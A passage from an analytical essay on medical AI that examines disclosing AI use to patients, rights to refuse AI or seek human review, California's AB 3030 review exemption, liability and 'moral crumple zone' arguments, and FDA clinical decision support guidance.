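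The argument from autonomy is that an AI can bring somebody else's values into a patient's decision. Hatherley's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality, and DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses that aim for tight control of blood sugar. Tight control raises the risk that blood sugar will fall dangerously low, and some patients would rather accept higher readings. Another worry is that a doctor who relies on an opaque system can't explain the diagnosis.

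Hatherley points out that textbooks contain values too. He thinks an AI poses little threat to autonomy as long as it only assists, the clinician knows which values it contains, and the patient and clinician still discuss the options. Disclosure would not solve the problem of opacity either, because telling a patient about the AI doesn't help a doctor explain a diagnosis.

These replies assume an attentive clinician, but many clinicians in the experiments followed wrong advice. Hatherley would answer that the fault is then in giving the AI too large a role, whether or not the patient knows about it. He is probably right that this is the main fault. But patients who never learn that an AI was involved are less likely to find out that a doctor has misused it, and less able to complain.

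### A right to refuse the AI

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning, which they can exercise only if someone tells them about the AI. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers care planned entirely by an AI, from a strong version, which covers any care that involves one. A human in the loop automatically satisfies the weak version, so when a doctor signs the report, only the strong version would let the patient refuse the AI's involvement.

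Ploug and Holm give several grounds for a right to refuse AI, including the doctor's role in helping patients work out what they want, and the bias and opacity of AI systems. A doctor's review might partly address both. Their most distinctive ground is that people may act on rational concerns about society's future. A concern counts as rational if the patient can explain how society might end up in a bad state, and the explanation is consistent and fits the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgement of informed people. For example, patients might fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis, or that AI will take control of key institutions. Having a radiologist sign off on the AI's output doesn't address these fears, because the hospital is still buying and using the AI.

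Hatherley objects that this reasoning would justify far too many rights of refusal. People have long had rational concerns about managed care, the American system in which insurers control costs partly by limiting treatment, but patients have no general right to refuse it. A right to refuse AI would also become harder to honour as manufacturers build AI into X-ray machines and scanners, because hospitals would have to maintain a second set of equipment.

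*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts Ploug and Holm's conclusion but rejects this argument for it, because someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was reasonable. It bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. It limits the right where refusal would oblige a doctor to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, would cost too much, or would deprive other patients of adequate care.

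The limits based on cost and other patients' care would matter more as hospitals came to depend on AI. Today, a patient who refuses the AI's draft might add a few minutes to a radiologist's work. A hospital that had cut its radiology staff because an autonomous AI read most films would have to take those minutes from other patients' care. So the right to refuse could shrink just as doctors reviewed fewer individual cases, which is when some patients would most want to use it.

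It also helps to ask why a patient refuses. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* denies that autonomy gives patients unrestricted control over a clinician's thinking aids, but takes several specific objections more seriously. A patient may not want an outside company to have their records, may have suffered discrimination before, or may doubt that anyone has tested the model on people like them. Keeping the data inside the hospital could meet the first objection without removing the AI. A doctor's independent assessment might meet the last one, but a quick approval of the AI's draft probably wouldn't.

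The law is unsettled. According to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, British patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but it is less clear whether they may stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that European patients' rights law contains no explicit right to avoid automated medical decisions.

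A right to human review is easier for a hospital to honor, because it can keep the AI and call on a doctor only when a patient requests one. But a doctor still has to be available. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania with software that can classify chest X-rays when no trained reader is on site. According to the paper, patients don't learn that an AI read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a person to check it. After a false negative, a patient could go home with untreated, infectious tuberculosis.

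Brown and Yamoah want developers to build in a human override for such systems, but clinics use the software because radiologists are scarce. Ploug and Holm argue in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2022) that another independent AI could sometimes give the second opinion, which would partly address this problem. That would be cheap and quick, but it might be a weaker check than a doctor, because in the comparison on 2,133 written cases, language models' errors resembled each other's more than they resembled physicians'.

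### When disclosure becomes an excuse

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as it does with surgery, which would be assault without it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, warn that hospitals may try to use consent to justify AI systems that nobody has shown to be safe, effective and fair. Cohen had observed that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good reason to believe the AI's recommendation. Spector-Bagdady and London don't dispute the law but argue that a doctor with credible reason to think an AI is faulty can't make its use ethical by asking the patient to consent.

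They compare two tools. A patient can choose whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking a therapist, so it makes sense to ask for consent. An alarm that searches hospital records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, runs for every patient, and usually neither patient nor clinician can switch it off. The hospital has to prove that both tools work before using them. Once it has, asking patients to consent to the alarm on an admission form would add very little, because patients rarely read such forms and often their only alternative to signing is to go elsewhere.

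Hatherley also fears that hospitals could misuse disclosure as proof that they had done their duty. This is a good argument against treating disclosure as a substitute for safety, but it doesn't show that hospitals should keep quiet about AI that has passed proper tests.

Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu proposed in *JAMA* in 2025 that hospitals decide tool by tool whether to tell patients about AI. They focused on AI with human oversight, so they didn't think a clinician's involvement settled the matter. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello sets out the two considerations. One is the risk of physical harm, which depends on how severe the harm could be and how likely the AI's errors are to reach patients. The other is whether patients can act on the information, for example by opting out or changing their behaviour to protect themselves. Depending on the answers,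 the hospital should ask patients for permission, simply tell them, or do neither.

In this scheme, a clinician's review reduces the need for disclosure only to the extent that it stops errors from reaching patients. A hospital would therefore have to know how well its reviewers catch errors before it could cite their review as a reason for not telling patients about the AI.

Under the proposal, when hospitals tell patients about an AI tool, they should explain what it does, roughly how it works, what part the clinician plays, why they believe it improves care, how they monitor it, and what choices the patient has. According to the summary of the proposal in the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, doing this for every tool would be a mistake because it could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

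### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's approach is simpler. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health to say that AI generated the message and to give clear instructions for reaching a human. The AI notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) listed it as existing law in August 2026.

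None of this applies if a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has "read and reviewed" the message. The exemption wasn't in the original bill. The Medical Board of California (2024) lists it among recent amendments and describes it as covering written communications, but the final text covers any communication.

The law defines eight terms, including "clinic" and "physician's office", but not "reviewed". It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't require the reviewer to open the patient's record. The reviewer can be anyone licensed or certified under the relevant part of California's professional code, and doesn't have to be a doctor or know the patient.

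The study by Biro and colleagues shows how little such a review might achieve. According to PcMED Project, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, 4 of which contained errors. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, so roughly 53 faulty replies got past them among the 360 they handled. Yet 90% of the doctors had called the drafts trustworthy. In California, all 360 replies could have gone out without a notice, provided the doctors had read them. The researchers chose the messages, so the study doesn't estimate how often errors occur in practice.

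The exemption therefore lets review replace telling the patient, however good or bad the review is. A clinic may send an unread AI message with a notice, or have someone read it and send it without one. A reader may catch a wrong dose, which serves safety, whereas a notice lets patients know what they are relying on and may prompt them to check something that looks odd. The exemption also removes the requirement to include instructions for reaching a human, although patients can often reply to a message from a doctor's office.

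Two reasonable arguments support the exemption. A clinician who reads a message and sends it under their own name has taken responsibility for it, much as they would for a letter drafted by an assistant. The exemption also gives clinics that dislike the notice a reason to have clinicians read messages, and even hasty readers catch some errors. Both arguments would be stronger if the law required the clinician to check the message against the patient's record.

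According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, so the duty does not depend on review. Italy's law would therefore require disclosure in some ordinary cases where the other law would not.

| Case | California's AB 3030 | Italy's Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes a message about a test result and nobody reads it | Notice required | Disclosure required |
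| AI writes the message and a nurse reads it quickly | No notice | Disclosure required |
| A doctor follows an AI's diagnosis and writes to the patient unaided | No notice | Disclosure required |

California's law covers messages but not the AI that influenced the diagnosis. The Italian rule does cover that AI, but it applies to so many tools that hospitals may comply with a standard paragraph that nobody reads.

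### What disclosure costs in trust

Hatherley wrote in 2024 that there was no evidence that people's aversion to algorithms extends to the doctors who use them, but there is now. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 US adults each saw invented advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants gave ratings out of 5.

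| AI use in the advertisement | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The effects are fairly small, but people were less willing to book, which gives the materiality argument some of the support it lacked. The results also partly support Hatherley's doubts about whether the reaction is reasonable, because the ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI, even though an error in paperwork is usually less dangerous than one in treatment. The advertisements gave no reason for using AI, and a doctor who explained its benefits might lose less trust.

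Disclosure had an even smaller negative effect in a study of messages. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Members read replies to imagined questions about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer. Doctors wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5, now long out of date, wrote the others. The researchers varied the stated author separately from the real one, so some people read an AI's reply under a doctor's name.

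On a five-point scale, satisfaction was 0.30 points higher for replies written by the AI than for those written by doctors. It was 0.09 points lower when replies were labelled as AI-written than when no author was named. The researchers found no sign that the two effects depended on each other, so an AI reply labelled as such would score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled reply from a doctor. The seriousness of the question made no clear difference. However, the participants were volunteers on an advisory committee, who may be more trusting than other patients, and doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy.

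Satisfaction was about the same whether the reply named a human author or no author. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, a clinic that uses California's exemption leaves many patients with a false belief about who wrote to them.

Not telling patients can also damage their trust if they find out later. UC San Diego Health has told patients about AI-drafted replies since it began using them in 2023. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, its leaders argued that AI-assisted replies may differ noticeably from a doctor's usual style and lead patients to question whether they are authentic. Neither the advertisement experiment nor the Duke survey measured how patients react when they find out later, so nobody can yet compare that loss of trust with the small one caused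 by telling them at the start.

### Should patients know how thorough the review was?

UC San Diego tells patients in a notice that part of the message was "generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025), in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications*, describe the notice as an automated disclosure. The notice discloses more than California requires, but its standard wording doesn't show whether the doctor rewrote the draft or barely changed it.

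That difference could matter to them. Suppose two hospitals give patients the same notice and each send 1,000 AI-drafted messages, and 20 of each hospital's drafts contain a harmful error. Doctors at the first hospital catch 18 of the errors. Doctors at the second catch a third, as in the study by Biro and colleagues. Two errors reach patients from the first hospital and about 13 from the second. Patients of the second hospital don't know that they have more reason to query an unexpected dose.

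*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* recommends that clinicians explain the extent of human review. Measurements from a single review would be a poor way to explain this. Clinicians in the ear study took a median of three seconds per image with or without the AI, so speed doesn't distinguish checking from deferring. Researchers often measure how much clinicians change a draft, as *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes, but a doctor might leave a draft alone because it was good or because they barely read it.

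A plain description of the reviewer's task would be more useful. A notice could read: "An AI drafted this reply. A nurse read it but did not check it against your records." The hospital could also publish how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Most patients probably wouldn't look, but journalists and regulators might.

Patients would probably like such a notice less than a vaguer one. When Cavalier and colleagues asked people to rank five disclosures, the most popular described a message as "written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording gives too much credit to a doctor who only approved a draft. A hospital that mentions a doctor's review to reassure patients should at least not let them think the review was more careful than it was. Spector-Bagdady and London's warning applies here too, because telling patients that nobody checked their records doesn't make it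 safe to skip the check.

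## Would acceptance and accountability justify the requirement on their own?

A hospital might have good reasons to require doctors to review an AI's results even if it finds that their review makes the results no more accurate, or slightly less, as happened with some strong AIs in the written-case trials. More patients might use the service, and someone would answer for its mistakes. Some doctors would add that medicine is a relationship, which accuracy scores can't measure. Saying that a doctor's review serves "only" legitimacy implies that legitimacy is too weak a reason for a rule.

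### When acceptance improves health

An accurate test doesn't help a patient who refuses it. In an invented example, 100 patients have the same treatable disease. An AI alone detects the disease in 90% of the patients it tests, but only 60% of patients agree to use it. Adding a doctor's review lowers detection to 87%, because doctors sometimes wrongly override the AI, but raises agreement to 85%.

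| | AI alone | AI with review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who accept the test | 60 | 85 |
| Cases detected | 54 | about 74 |

Review makes the test worse but still finds 20 more cases. A study that recruited only people willing to use the AI on its own would miss this benefit and show review doing harm. The removal test therefore has to follow everyone who is offered the AI, including those who decline.

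The advantage lasts only while patients are much more reluctant to use the AI alone. Once more than about 82% accept it, the AI alone detects more cases. If experience raised acceptance to 90%, the AI alone would detect 81 cases. Acceptance could also fall, for instance after a well-publicised error. Patients may be less reluctant in a clinic than in a survey, since every young person in the AI group of the diabetic eye-screening trial completed the examination.

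A shortage of doctors can reverse the result too. Suppose doctors have time to cover only 50 of the 100 patients, and the rule forbids testing the others. The hospital then detects about 37 cases, compared with 54 if it used the AI alone for all 100. Doctors would need to cover more than about 73 of the 100 patients for the rule to increase detection.

The hospital could also offer review only to patients who want it. If the 60 who would accept the AI alone used it unreviewed, and the other 25 had a doctor's review, the hospital would detect about 76 cases. That is slightly more than with mandatory review, and it takes 25 reviews instead of 85. Some of the 60 would probably ask for a doctor's review if it cost them nothing, so the hospital would need more than 25 reviews. Still, in this example the uptake argument supports a right to review better than it supports a requirement.

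### The case for a person who answers

After a serious error, a patient may want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen to someone else. A doctor can give reasons, and the patient can sue the doctor or complain to a professional board. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, accepts that holding humans accountable is reasonable, because machines can't answer to society in a way that serves justice. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that professional regulation can weed out poor clinicians, but that no comparable mechanism exists for software companies.

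A doctor's involvement could also help an injured patient win compensation, even if the doctor catches no errors. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain that in England, a patient who sues the software company has to identify and prove a defect in an opaque product, which takes expensive expert evidence. A negligence claim against the clinician is simpler. The hospital must also pay for its employee's negligence (vicarious liability), so the patient has a defendant with money.

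But the patient must first show that the clinician was negligent. If a careful radiologist could easily have missed the same tumour, the clinician's signature may not help the patient get compensation. If the claim succeeds, the clinician takes the blame for harm they may have had little chance of preventing.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish, who studies automation, argues that a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, can act as a "moral crumple zone" that protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

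One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

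Rules can create the same problem. American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it, although software does much of the flying. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the plane, the autopilot is still considered to have worked, and the failure can only be attributed to the pilot. Elish argues that this happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people.

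A rule that gives a doctor the final say over an AI's output could have a similar effect, since every error that reaches a patient becomes one the doctor failed to catch. Companies have a commercial reason to like this arrangement because, as Lawton and colleagues note, software sold as support for clinicians gets to market faster and more cheaply than software sold as diagnostic.

People sometimes blame the manufacturer rather than the operator. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses of radiation, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could tell the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. A radiologist who signs an AI's report is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the missed tumour was on the screen. An outsider would think the radiologist had a fair chance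 to see it, even if their workload left them a few seconds per film.

### How mock jurors judge disagreement with an AI

Elish studied blame in the press and popular opinion, not in court. Few malpractice cases involving AI have produced public verdicts, so researchers have asked laypeople to judge hypothetical cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

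| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The same group then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, nearly 75% of jurors found a failure in the duty of care. When the radiologist had also looked beforehand, 53% did. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the extra reading protected the radiologist without helping the patient. It might help in other cases,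 but it would take time in every case.

In Germany, malpractice cases depend heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so jurors' reactions may matter less there. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore surveyed 248 German physicians as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. Everyone read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The dose was either standard or nonstandard, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

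| Who judged | Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Standard | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| American adults | Nonstandard | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| German adults | Standard | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| German adults | Nonstandard | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| German physicians | Standard | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| German physicians | Nonstandard | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Doctors got higher ratings for the same treatment when the AI had agreed with them. The differences are mostly small, and two of the six could be due to chance, but all of them point the same way. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 people by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

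These judgements give doctors a reason to agree with the AI regardless of their own opinion. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that this leads to needless follow-up tests for patients and the anxiety they cause. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* predicts that this pressure will grow, because doctors may face legal claims for ignoring an AI tool once it becomes part of standard care.

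Fear of blame should make doctors override the AI less often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, so with a very accurate AI it might reduce errors. But a doctor who agrees with the AI to avoid blame isn't exercising the judgement they are supposed to answer for, so holding doctors accountable in this way can turn a real review into a formality.

In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* viewpoint, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argue that hospitals expect doctors to use AI to avoid errors but leave them responsible for knowing when to ignore it, which places an "almost superhuman" burden on them, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*. They cite research in which people saw doctors as more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports their warning that this "no-win" position could lead to burnout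 and, in turn, more medical errors.

The three want hospitals to support doctors rather than remove them, by providing training, checklists and data on how the AI's advice has turned out. They also want lawmakers to clarify who is responsible. These changes would make the burden fairer but review more expensive, and the added expense is harder to justify if review prevents no errors.

### Could a hospital or manufacturer answer instead?

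Of the things an injured patient may want, compensation is the easiest to get from someone other than a doctor. Vicarious liability makes the employer pay, but it still requires a finding against the clinician. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and personal life even if the employer pays. A patient could instead sue the hospital for its own failings, such as poor training.

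Making the manufacturer liable would put the cost on the company that controls the design. Lawton and colleagues doubt that English law was ready for this in early 2024. The product liability regime dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. It also covers only the state of a product when it was supplied, so a fault introduced by a later update might not count. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for developers and clinicians to share the risk through an insurance pool. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favours strict liability, paying for harm without proof of fault, spread more widely among the parties involved. An injured patient would probably do better under strict liability than under a rule that a doctor must sign off, since they wouldn't have to show that the doctor was careless.

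A doctor can explain a result when a patient asks, even without having approved it beforehand. Discipline is harder to replace. A regulator can take an unsafe product off the market, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the FDA had raised the idea of assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. A hospital could also name one doctor who chooses the AI, monitors it and can switch it off. A professional board could discipline that doctor for ignoring signs that the AI was getting worse. This would be fairer than disciplining a radiologist for missing one abnormality among several hundred normal films, because the named doctor would control what they were held accountable for.

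Lawton and colleagues suggest changing the clinician's job instead. An AI for diabetes could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, and the patient and doctor would then choose a treatment. A doctor can fairly answer for a decision they understood and made. This is a good argument for involving doctors in decisions, but not for having them sign off on decisions the AI has already made.

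The substitutes are mostly proposals. Axios noted that who is liable for an AI's errors remained largely unaddressed, though Utah's contract with Nolla shows that a state can settle part of this question before a programme starts. Where nobody has settled it, removing the reviewer could leave an injured patient with no practical way to get compensation. Accountability is therefore a good reason to keep the requirement for now, but it becomes a much weaker one once a hospital or manufacturer accepts liability and someone can explain and investigate errors.

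### Medicine as a relationship

The American Medical Association (AMA) offers a reason for the requirement that doesn't depend on uptake or lawsuits. John Whyte, its chief executive, said in response to the *JAMA* argument for autonomous AI that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. If so, an AI could outperform doctors at every task, including diagnosis and prescribing, and still not provide what patients go to a doctor for. In Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs a Texas Medical Association committee on AI, expects that replacing physicians' decisions with autonomous agents would lead to "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship".

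The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) argues that physicians' tasks will change but their responsibilities will not. The first responsibility is to preserve trust through human connection, which includes helping patients make sense of information and live with uncertainty. Another is to exercise clinical judgement, weighing competing risks against what the particular patient wants. Someone deciding whether to stop chemotherapy may well want to talk to a person who knows them, however good the AI's forecast is.

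It is less clear that this supports reviewing every output. The framework's stated aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Under it, physicians would help define "where human oversight remains essential", which suggests that in some places it is not. Yet the AMA policy that Pierce describes, adopted the same summer, says that AI tools for diagnosis and prescribing must be used at the direction of the treating physician. The two conflict if direction means approving each result, but not if a physician can direct an AI by setting its limits in advance, as clinicians do for insulin software.

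The relationship argument is strongest for a family doctor who discusses a diagnosis with a patient, and weakest for a radiologist who signs a report on someone they will never meet. The family doctor could have the same conversation whether or not the radiologist had signed. The requirement may even weaken the relationship between doctors and patients if signing takes time they could have spent together.

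EMARKETER reports that in a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, 99% said physicians should retain final authority over AI recommendations. But doctors have their own standing and income to protect, and the survey can't show whether patients are better off when doctors have the final say.

### Patients who have no doctor

Requiring a doctor's involvement places little burden on patients who already have a doctor. But it may also deny AI to patients who live hours from a clinic or can't afford a visit. The rule gives these patients neither a relationship with a doctor nor someone accountable for their care, because no doctor is available to them.

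In the invented example, when doctors could cover only half of the 100 patients, the rule harmed only those they couldn't cover. Among the 50 they covered, about 37 cases were detected under the rule, compared with 27 under the AI alone. Among the other 50, the AI alone would have detected 27 cases, but under the rule none were detected. People choosing between an AI and an AI with a doctor may sincerely prefer the doctor, but their preference is a poor reason to deny the AI to people who have no such choice.

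Defenders of the requirement can reply that exempting places without reviewers would create two classes of patient. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* cites the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that doctors aided by AI will be the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be its "economy class". Even if review adds no accuracy, poorer patients could be worse off because they would have no doctor to talk to or hold responsible. Governments might also feel less pressure to train doctors for places that lack them. But withholding the AI doesn't supply those doctors. An exemption that made the manufacturer or health system liable for errors would serve the requirement's purposes better for these patients than the requirement itself does.

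An exemption alone may not bring AI to clinics without a radiologist. *The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages* found that worries about liability, and distrust among radiologists and the public, are slowing its adoption. These clinics still have to persuade patients to trust the result and decide who pays if it is wrong.

### Acceptance that rests on a false belief

In the uptake example, 25 patients accept the test only if a doctor reviews it. Some may want a person to talk to and hold responsible, which the hospital can honestly offer. Others may wrongly assume that the doctor catches the AI's mistakes, when review lowers detection from 90% to 87%. Most of them still benefit from taking the test, but they agreed to it because the hospital let them believe that review made it safer.

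*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether one appears to be. When a human seems to have meaningful influence but has none, the paper describes the human as a "bait-and-switch" that calms people's concerns without offering them real recourse. A patient who disputes a signed report expects the radiologist to be able to reconsider it. If the radiologist has neither the time nor the authority to do so, they can only repeat the AI's answer.

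They also see a harm to public debate. If people believe doctors check every result, they have little reason to ask whether an AI should be doing the work alone, or what tests it should have to pass first. A requirement that reassures the public could protect a weak AI from scrutiny.

Appearances can sometimes be worth protecting for their own sake, but the usual reasons don't carry over easily to a doctor's signature. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that American judges must step aside from a case if they merely appear biased, because public faith in the courts depends on it. A judge who steps aside, though, actually hands the case to someone else. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also suggest that a care robot might do more good if it feels human to the person it looks after, but that person benefits from the comfort itself. Patients use a doctor's signature as evidence about risk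 when they decide whether to start a treatment or seek a second opinion, so they may choose badly if that evidence is false.

A hospital might answer that the false belief saves lives, since it brings in patients who would otherwise go untested. The hospital could find out how much acceptance depends on that belief by telling patients that the doctor does not make the test more accurate but will explain the result and answer for it. In the example, acceptance could fall from 85% to about 62% before the reviewed test detected fewer cases than the AI alone. If acceptance stayed above that level, the hospital could keep the review and defend it openly. If it fell further, nearly all of the extra acceptance had come from the false belief, and the hospital could not honestly cite higher acceptance as a reason to require review.

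## Which laws treat the two purposes as one?

A hospital that keeps a doctor's review to reassure patients, or to give them someone who answers for the AI, can say so. Lawmakers could too, but Crootof and colleagues complain that they rarely say what the clinician is for. This omission does the most damage when a law also drops another protection because a clinician is present. If the clinician catches few errors, patients lose that protection and get little safety in return.

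We can ask the same four questions about each rule. Which purpose does it state? Does anyone have to show that review works? Does the reviewer get enough time, training and authority? What other safeguard does the rule relax because a clinician is there?

### Software that a doctor can check

American law treats most software for diagnosing or treating patients as a medical device, and companies often need the FDA's permission to sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted clinical decision support software that meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in guidance it revised in January 2026.

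1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of readings from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

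An AI that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it remains a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its reports. Software that works from symptoms, ordinary test results or a radiologist's written findings may qualify.

The fourth criterion explains why Congress was willing to let such software go unregulated. If a doctor can see why a program recommends a drug and can judge whether those reasons apply to the patient, the doctor makes the decision and the program works much like a reference book, so the doctor's judgement takes the place of the FDA's review.

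The FDA's rules on software for patients show this substitution clearly. A program that uses someone's cholesterol and medical record to list suitable drugs can be exempt from device regulation if it gives the list to a doctor. If it gives the same list to the patient, the FDA considers it a device. The program is equally accurate in both cases, so the exemption depends on the doctor being there.

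The criterion is meant to improve safety by stopping doctors from relying too heavily on software. But the ability to review a recommendation does more for accountability than for safety. A doctor who could have checked and didn't can fairly be asked why, but the patient is safer only if the doctor did check. The law therefore treats the ability to check, which makes it fair to hold the doctor responsible, as if it protected the patient from error.

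To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain what the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and tested it, and how its reasoning applies to the individual patient. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may use other methods. The agency says they may "in some cases" need to test whether people can use the software as intended, but it does not ask them to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations.

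### What the January 2026 guidance changed

The FDA's 2022 guidance in effect required software to offer a list of options, according to the law firm Covington. A program that named a single drug was a device, even if no other drug made sense. The FDA still says that software giving a specific output or directive fails the third criterion. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

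One FDA example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is software that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If that software also analyses the image, the FDA will regulate it.

*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, describes software that gives a single recommendation as potentially "non-device". But the FDA has only promised not to enforce the rules against such software, and it could reverse that decision without any change in the law. Covington, another law firm, notes that the agency doesn't explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. A company that wants to avoid regulation will therefore make the first judgement about whether its own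 product has to offer alternatives.

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list followed wrong advice more than twice as often as those who saw a single answer. The old insistence on lists therefore had no clear safety advantage, although it may seem that doctors would think more when given a list and be quicker to click "accept" when given a single answer.

The FDA also now excludes software for time-critical decisions mainly under the fourth criterion, rather than the third as before, because a professional "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. The National Law Review points out that at least one statement linking urgency to the third criterion remains, possibly by oversight. The practical result is much the same. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease can escape enforcement, but one that predicts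 a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. A sepsis alarm also remains a device.

The new reasoning is better, because a shortage of time makes review harder. But the FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not how busy the doctor is. A family doctor may have weeks to choose a blood pressure drug but only two minutes between patients to think about it. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA simply writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The developer can't promise that on a clinic's behalf, and the guidance doesn't require anyone to check.

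The third change is that the FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth criterion. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, where a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a doctor fails to act because the software gave no prompt. It says urgency makes the bias worse. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA's only support is a 2004 aeronautics paper, written before smartphones were widely used.

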